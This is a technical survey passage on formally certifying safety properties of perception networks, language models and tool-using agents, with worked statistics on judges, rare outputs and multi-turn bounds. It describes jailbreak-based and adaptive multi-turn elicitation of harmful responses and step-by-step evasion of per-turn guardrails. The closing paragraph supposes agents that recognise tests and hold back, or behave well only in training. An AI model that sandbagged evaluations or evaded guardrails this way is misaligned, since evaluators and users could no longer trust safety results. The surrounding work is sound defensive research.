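In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) avoid the problem by writing the STL specification for the whole vehicle. They tested a simulated emergency braking system that uses a deep neural network for perception. A falsifier works with a second program that analyses the network's mistakes. In the braking example, the specification would stay the same, and the simulator would supply the true gap.

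Combining the two searches helps because many perception errors are harmless. If the network misses the stopped car at 100 metres but detects it at 80, the braking car still stops in time. The same miss at 15 metres may cause a collision. The search can therefore concentrate on situations where a perception error would make the vehicle violate its specification.

A specification for the whole vehicle can miss errors that happen to do no harm in the tested scenes. A network that never detects pedestrians on the pavement passes every test in which they stay there. The result also depends on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones.

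The alternative is to write rules about the network's output, which for each video frame is a list of detected objects with their types, positions and confidences. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) can express such rules across frames. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks rules written in TQTL, or in an extension of it with spatial operators, while a perception system runs, and connects the tool to the driving simulator CARLA.

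For example, a rule might require that whenever the network detects a pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.8, it detects the same pedestrian in the next two frames with a confidence of at least 0.6. Confidences of 0.85, 0.7 and 0.3 break this rule. The last one is 0.3 too low, but the robustness value, computed with the usual minimums and maximums, is only −0.05, because the first confidence is only 0.05 above the threshold at which the rule applies. The margin is therefore a poor measure of how badly the network lost track of the pedestrian.

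Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) argue in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* that scoring a network frame by frame is inadequate when the network is part of a vehicle. Their Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic combines spatial and temporal operators. Some of its checks need no labels of what was in the scene, such as flagging an object that vanishes for one frame and then reappears.

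Consistency checks can't find errors that are consistent. If the network never detects a pedestrian, that pedestrian isn't on its list of objects, so any rule about "every detected pedestrian" still holds. A network that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post in every frame also passes. To find these errors, testers need labelled images or a simulator that provides the true positions. Even a perfect list of objects doesn't show that the car will brake, so testers still need a specification for the whole vehicle.

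### Certifying a language model by sampling prompts

A language model's response has no natural margin either, but statistical model checking needs only a pass-or-fail verdict on each run. Researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere therefore draw prompts at random from a stated distribution, label the responses with an automatic judge, and use the labels to compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, which they call a certificate.

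Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, applied this to social bias. In each run, the program puts a random prefix in front of several prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The run passes if a bias detector finds no bias across the responses. The prefixes came from three distributions:

- random tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes;
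- mixtures of known jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training;
- random changes to a jailbreak's embedding, the numbers that represent it inside the model. This requires access to the model's internals.

The two distributions based on jailbreaks were especially effective at producing biased responses. Larger models were not consistently less biased than smaller ones.

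*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to conversations. The specification is an "always" requirement that no response at any turn reveal a given piece of dangerous information. The program links questions with similar meanings into a graph, then draws a sequence of questions by picking them at random, following a path through the graph, or adapting to the model's answers. The adaptive version tends to move towards the harmful goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal. The program can also make a path end in a high-risk question.

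The highest certified lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic response was 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were the safest models, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risks. Anthropic and other developers have since released newer models.

A bound of 70% doesn't require many runs. If 42 of 50 conversations are harmful, the 95% interval starts at 71%. But the figure applies only to a distribution that imitates an attacker, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users receive a harmful response. Wang and colleagues also write that an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 would mean at least 40% of the possible sequences can trigger a catastrophic response. This follows only if all sequences are equally likely. If the distribution favours some sequences, a small share of them could account for the 40%.

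*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing prompt distributions, so that testers don't have to write a new program for every property. For driving scenes in which a car turns right in the rain, it certifies that at most 10% of responses from Qwen-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, are safe. It also certifies, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) uses certificates instead of fixed test sets for questions about a supplied text.

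Stricter certificates can require a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies that a detector still recognises a harmful prompt after an attacker has altered it. The certification used 1,000,000 random samples for each of 50 prompts and took about two weeks on eight GPUs. The 99% confidence level applies to each prompt separately, so the chance that at least one of the 50 certificates is wrong could be as high as 50%.

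### When the judge makes mistakes

These certificates count the judge's labels, not actual violations. A summary of the conversation study, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, describes the judge as based on ChatGPT. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's outputs truly violate a specification, and that the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. The expected share of flagged outputs is

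$$0.001\times0.9+0.999\times0.01=0.01089\approx1.1\%.$$

The measured rate is eleven times the true rate, and only about one in twelve flagged outputs is a real violation. A model with no violations would still have a measured rate of 1.0%, and more runs would not correct this error.

If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let *m* be the share of outputs that the judge flags, *s* the share of violations it catches and *f* the share of good outputs it wrongly flags. The true violation rate is then

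$$v=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

The correction is unreliable when violations are rare. If the judge flags 109 of 10,000 outputs, the 95% interval for the measured rate *m* is 0.90% to 1.31%, so the violation rate *v* could be anything from 0 to 0.35%. An error in the false-positive rate *f* matters just as much. If the judge wrongly flags 0.9% of good outputs instead of 1%, a measured rate of 1.089% implies a violation rate of 0.21% instead of 0.1%. People would have to label about 38,000 good outputs to estimate *f* to within 0.1 percentage points.

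People can save work by checking only the flagged outputs. If nine of the 109 flagged outputs are real violations, the 95% interval for the rate of violations that the judge catches is 0.041% to 0.171%. The lower limit also holds for the rate of all violations, however many the judge misses. For the upper limit, testers must divide by *s*, the fraction of violations the judge catches, which gives 0.19% if *s* is 90% and 0.34% if it is 50%. Measuring *s* is difficult because only about one of the 9,891 unflagged outputs is a violation. Testers can try the judge on known violations, but the ones it misses in practice may be of a different kind.

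False flags also accumulate over a conversation. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each good response, it flags about 5% of harmless five-turn conversations and 39% of harmless 50-turn ones. Judge error matters less for a model that often fails. If the judge catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a measured failure rate of 70% corresponds to a true rate of about 76%.

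Some errors come from the written rule rather than the model judge that applies it. *NL-PAC* (2026) derives lower bounds on the risk of error for model judges given an ambiguous specification, and these bounds do not fall as the number of samples grows.

### Bounds from the model's own probabilities

Anyone who runs a language model on their own computer can read the probability it assigns to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so testers can calculate how likely a particular harmful response is without waiting for the model to produce it.

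*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. If no sampled response is harmful, the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is zero. Their program instead builds a tree of partial responses. It first explores probable branches that produce internal activity similar to that of known harmful responses, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. The sum can't exceed the true probability, even if the search is poor, so the bound needs no confidence level.

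In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, each method could generate up to 1,000 tokens. Random sampling found nothing harmful and gave an interval of 0 to 4.9% for the probability of a harmful response. The tree search gave a lower bound of about 6 in 10 million. If that were the true probability, testers would need about 5 million random responses for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.

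The upper bound is still about 80,000 times the lower bound, so the result proves that a harmful response is possible but not that it is rare. The definition of "harmful" was also crude. In three of the four experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so even a refusal that mentioned one would count.

### Unrolling a model into a Markov chain

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, September 2026) presents a method that gives both a lower and an upper bound. An autoregressive model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The model is therefore a Markov chain if the state is the entire text so far.

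The full chain is far too large, so the program follows only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5%. It also abandons any path whose total probability falls below 1 in 10,000, and it cuts off paths that reach 20 tokens. PRISM, the exact checker, then computes the probability that a completed text has the property φ. If *M* is the model and *D* the reduced chain, then

$$P_D(\varphi)\le P_M(\varphi)\le P_D(\varphi)+P_D(\text{abandoned})+P_D(\text{cut off}).$$

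The upper bound assumes that every unfinished path would satisfy the property. For example, if 90% of the probability lies on completed texts that satisfy the property, 4% on texts that violate it and 6% on unfinished paths, the true probability of satisfying it is between 90% and 96%. These bounds have no sampling error for a single input.

The first case study tested a small model that lists the manufacturing steps for a part. The specification required each plan to begin with exactly one shaping operation, followed by any number of refining operations and then any finishing operations. Spieker and colleagues compared versions of the model trained on different shares of the data. Accuracy here means the share of test parts for which the most probable tokens give the correct plan.

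| Share of data used for training | Accuracy | Parts with a certified probability of at least 90% of correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 25% |
| 15% | 100% | 58% |
| 30% | 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy almost stopped improving once the model was trained on 10% of the data, but the certified share kept rising. Much of the uncertified probability lies on unfinished paths, so a low certified share doesn't mean that the model often breaks the rule. In versions trained on at least 10% of the data, none of the completed plans broke the rule. In the version trained on 70%, an average of 2.6% of the probability was on unfinished paths, so the average probability of a violation is between 0 and 2.6%.

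The program can also extract the most probable violation. For the version trained on only 1% of the data, this was a plan with a probability of 0.35% that began with grinding, a finishing operation.

The certificate also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. For the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the data, the certified share stayed at 97% or more up to a temperature of 1.0 and fell sharply at 1.3.

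The second case study used a larger model that writes molecules in a text notation. A separate program checked whether the molecules were chemically valid. The search found at least one valid molecule for 90 of 200 prompts. For those prompts, the completed texts had a total probability of 24.8% on average, and the valid molecules among them had 8.4%. Spieker and colleagues conclude that about two-thirds of the probability on completed texts goes to invalid molecules.

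This holds only for the texts that the program completed, which leaves out about three-quarters of the probability. Unless the program had already rejected many of the remaining texts as malformed, the true probability of a valid molecule could be from 8% to about 84%. The paper attributes most of this gap to the limit of 20 tokens, but on average only 1.8% of the probability reached that limit.

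Long texts are a more basic obstacle. If the program discards 1% of the remaining probability at each token, it has discarded 18% after 20 tokens and over 99% after 500. The upper bound is then close to 1, whatever the model does. So far, Spieker and colleagues have tested the method only on two models of the older GPT-2 type, and not on texts much longer than 20 tokens.

### Estimating rare outputs

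In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked the narrower question of how often a random prompt makes a model choose one particular token next. The model always picks the token with the highest logit, the raw score it gives each candidate. They used small models with one, two and four layers and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually find no prompt that produced the chosen token.

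To check the estimates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in that many runs, so the rarest reference values could easily be off by half.

They compared importance sampling, which uses prompts that make the token more common, with activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability from the model's internal numbers without finding a prompt that produces the token. The better version of activation extrapolation splits these numbers into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts. This turns 65,536 prompts into about 4.3 billion artificial cases, but the estimate is reliable only if the parts are independent.

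Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it fails when nobody can find an input that produces the output in question, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

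Earlier researchers adjusted each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities before scoring the methods, but testers would not know those probabilities in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed this step by using a scoring rule that also works when an estimate is exactly zero. They also applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal numbers, which can change in small steps, unlike the words of a prompt.

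When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the best extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate, which is the less dangerous error in a safety test. Neither method gives a guaranteed upper limit. The splitting method, for example, draws its cases from a fitted approximation of the model's internal numbers, and its estimate is wrong if the fit is poor.

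*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability in full-size models, the probability that the model responds to that query with the unwanted behaviour. A query that never produces a harmful response in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The paper then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability among many more queries.

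The forecast relies on a pattern in the tail. If *p* is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

$$-\ln(-\ln p)\approx c+d\ln n,$$

where *c* and *d* are constants that the program fits to the ten highest values. Suppose that one query in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. With ten times as many queries it shrinks by the same factor again, to about 2.7, and then to about 1.8. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%.

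Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes for the worst query, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

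The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from the model's refusals. It also relies on only ten values and can't account for kinds of queries too rare to appear among the 900.

### Whether these scores can serve as margins

For a rule that forbids a single token, the logits give a proper robustness value, which is the highest logit among the other tokens minus the forbidden token's logit. Apart from ties, it is positive exactly when the model satisfies the rule. However, the tail of its distribution can still be hard to predict. Wu and Hilton fitted a normal distribution to this difference and used it to estimate how often the forbidden token would have the highest logit. The estimates were barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

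A model can give the same dangerous advice in thousands of wordings, so the advice can be likely overall even if one particular wording is unlikely. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific answer because this is fast, and they acknowledge that this probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions.

The probability that a prompt elicits the whole behaviour is a better margin, though it describes the prompt rather than a single response. If testers tolerate a probability of 1 in 1,000, a prompt at 1 in a million is below the limit by a factor of 1,000. Testers can use these values to rank prompts or guide a search. However, no Lipschitz bound limits how fast the value changes from one prompt to another. Changing one word might raise the probability a thousandfold, so a large margin for one prompt does not guarantee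 any margin for similar prompts.

A judge's score is an even weaker measure of the margin. If a judge rates risk from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.7, then 0.7 minus the score is negative exactly when the judge flags the response, and the judge may be wrong. A score of 0.1 may mean only that the judge did not understand the response. Such scores can help people decide which responses to read first, but a report should not present them as distances from harm.

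Combining the scores of individual turns can miss an unsafe conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe even though every turn stays below the risk threshold. For example, a user might ask for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time. If the threshold is 0.7 and the highest turn score is 0.5, the "always" rule gives a margin of 0.2, although the user now has the whole procedure. The judge therefore needs to score the conversation so far, not only the latest turn.

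### Traces of agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a search engine or an email program. Its trace is a list of events, which suits temporal logic well. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives two examples:

$$\mathbf G(\neg\textit{auth}\Rightarrow\neg\textit{access}),\qquad \mathbf G(\textit{tool\_call}\Rightarrow\mathbf X\,\textit{verify\_output}).$$

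The first formula forbids access to data while the agent is not authenticated. In the second, **X** means "at the next step", so the agent must check each tool's output immediately. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an example in which two runs give the same correct answer to a question about code, but one of them never retrieved anything to base the answer on, so checking only the final answer is not enough.

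These predicates are either true or false, so they have no margin in value, but time robustness can still apply. If an agent must confirm a payment within five steps and does so after two, it has three steps to spare. Some requirements need more than true-or-false statements. The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window doesn't fit naturally into the basic logic, which can't add up numbers.

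A monitor also needs records that contain the information its rules refer to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules to recorded attacks from existing agent-security benchmarks and found that gaps in the traces limit this approach as much as the specification language does. If a log records that an agent sent an email but not the address, no formula can determine whether private data went to an outsider.

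Single-step results can be misleading for long runs. If each turn of a conversation is safe with a probability of at least 99%, whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe is only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve this guarantee by grouping similar stages of a conversation and tracking how a safety margin changes between turns.

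*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which testers want to show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task. Suppose the task has four milestones. The testers start the agent ten times at each one, and it fails all 40 times. At 97.5% confidence, they still cannot rule out a success probability as high as 8.8% at every milestone, because an agent with that probability would fail all 40 times in 2.5% of such tests.

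The number of attempts the agent can safely have then depends on what happens after a failure. If it must start over, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 16,600 for any given four attempts. Such a run could start at 166 points in 169 attempts, so the probability of completing the task is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and it can have only ten attempts before the probability exceeds 1%.

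Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a milestone in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the test does not check this assumption. The assumption would fail if the agent recognised the test and held back. Wu and Hilton imagine a similar case, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training.
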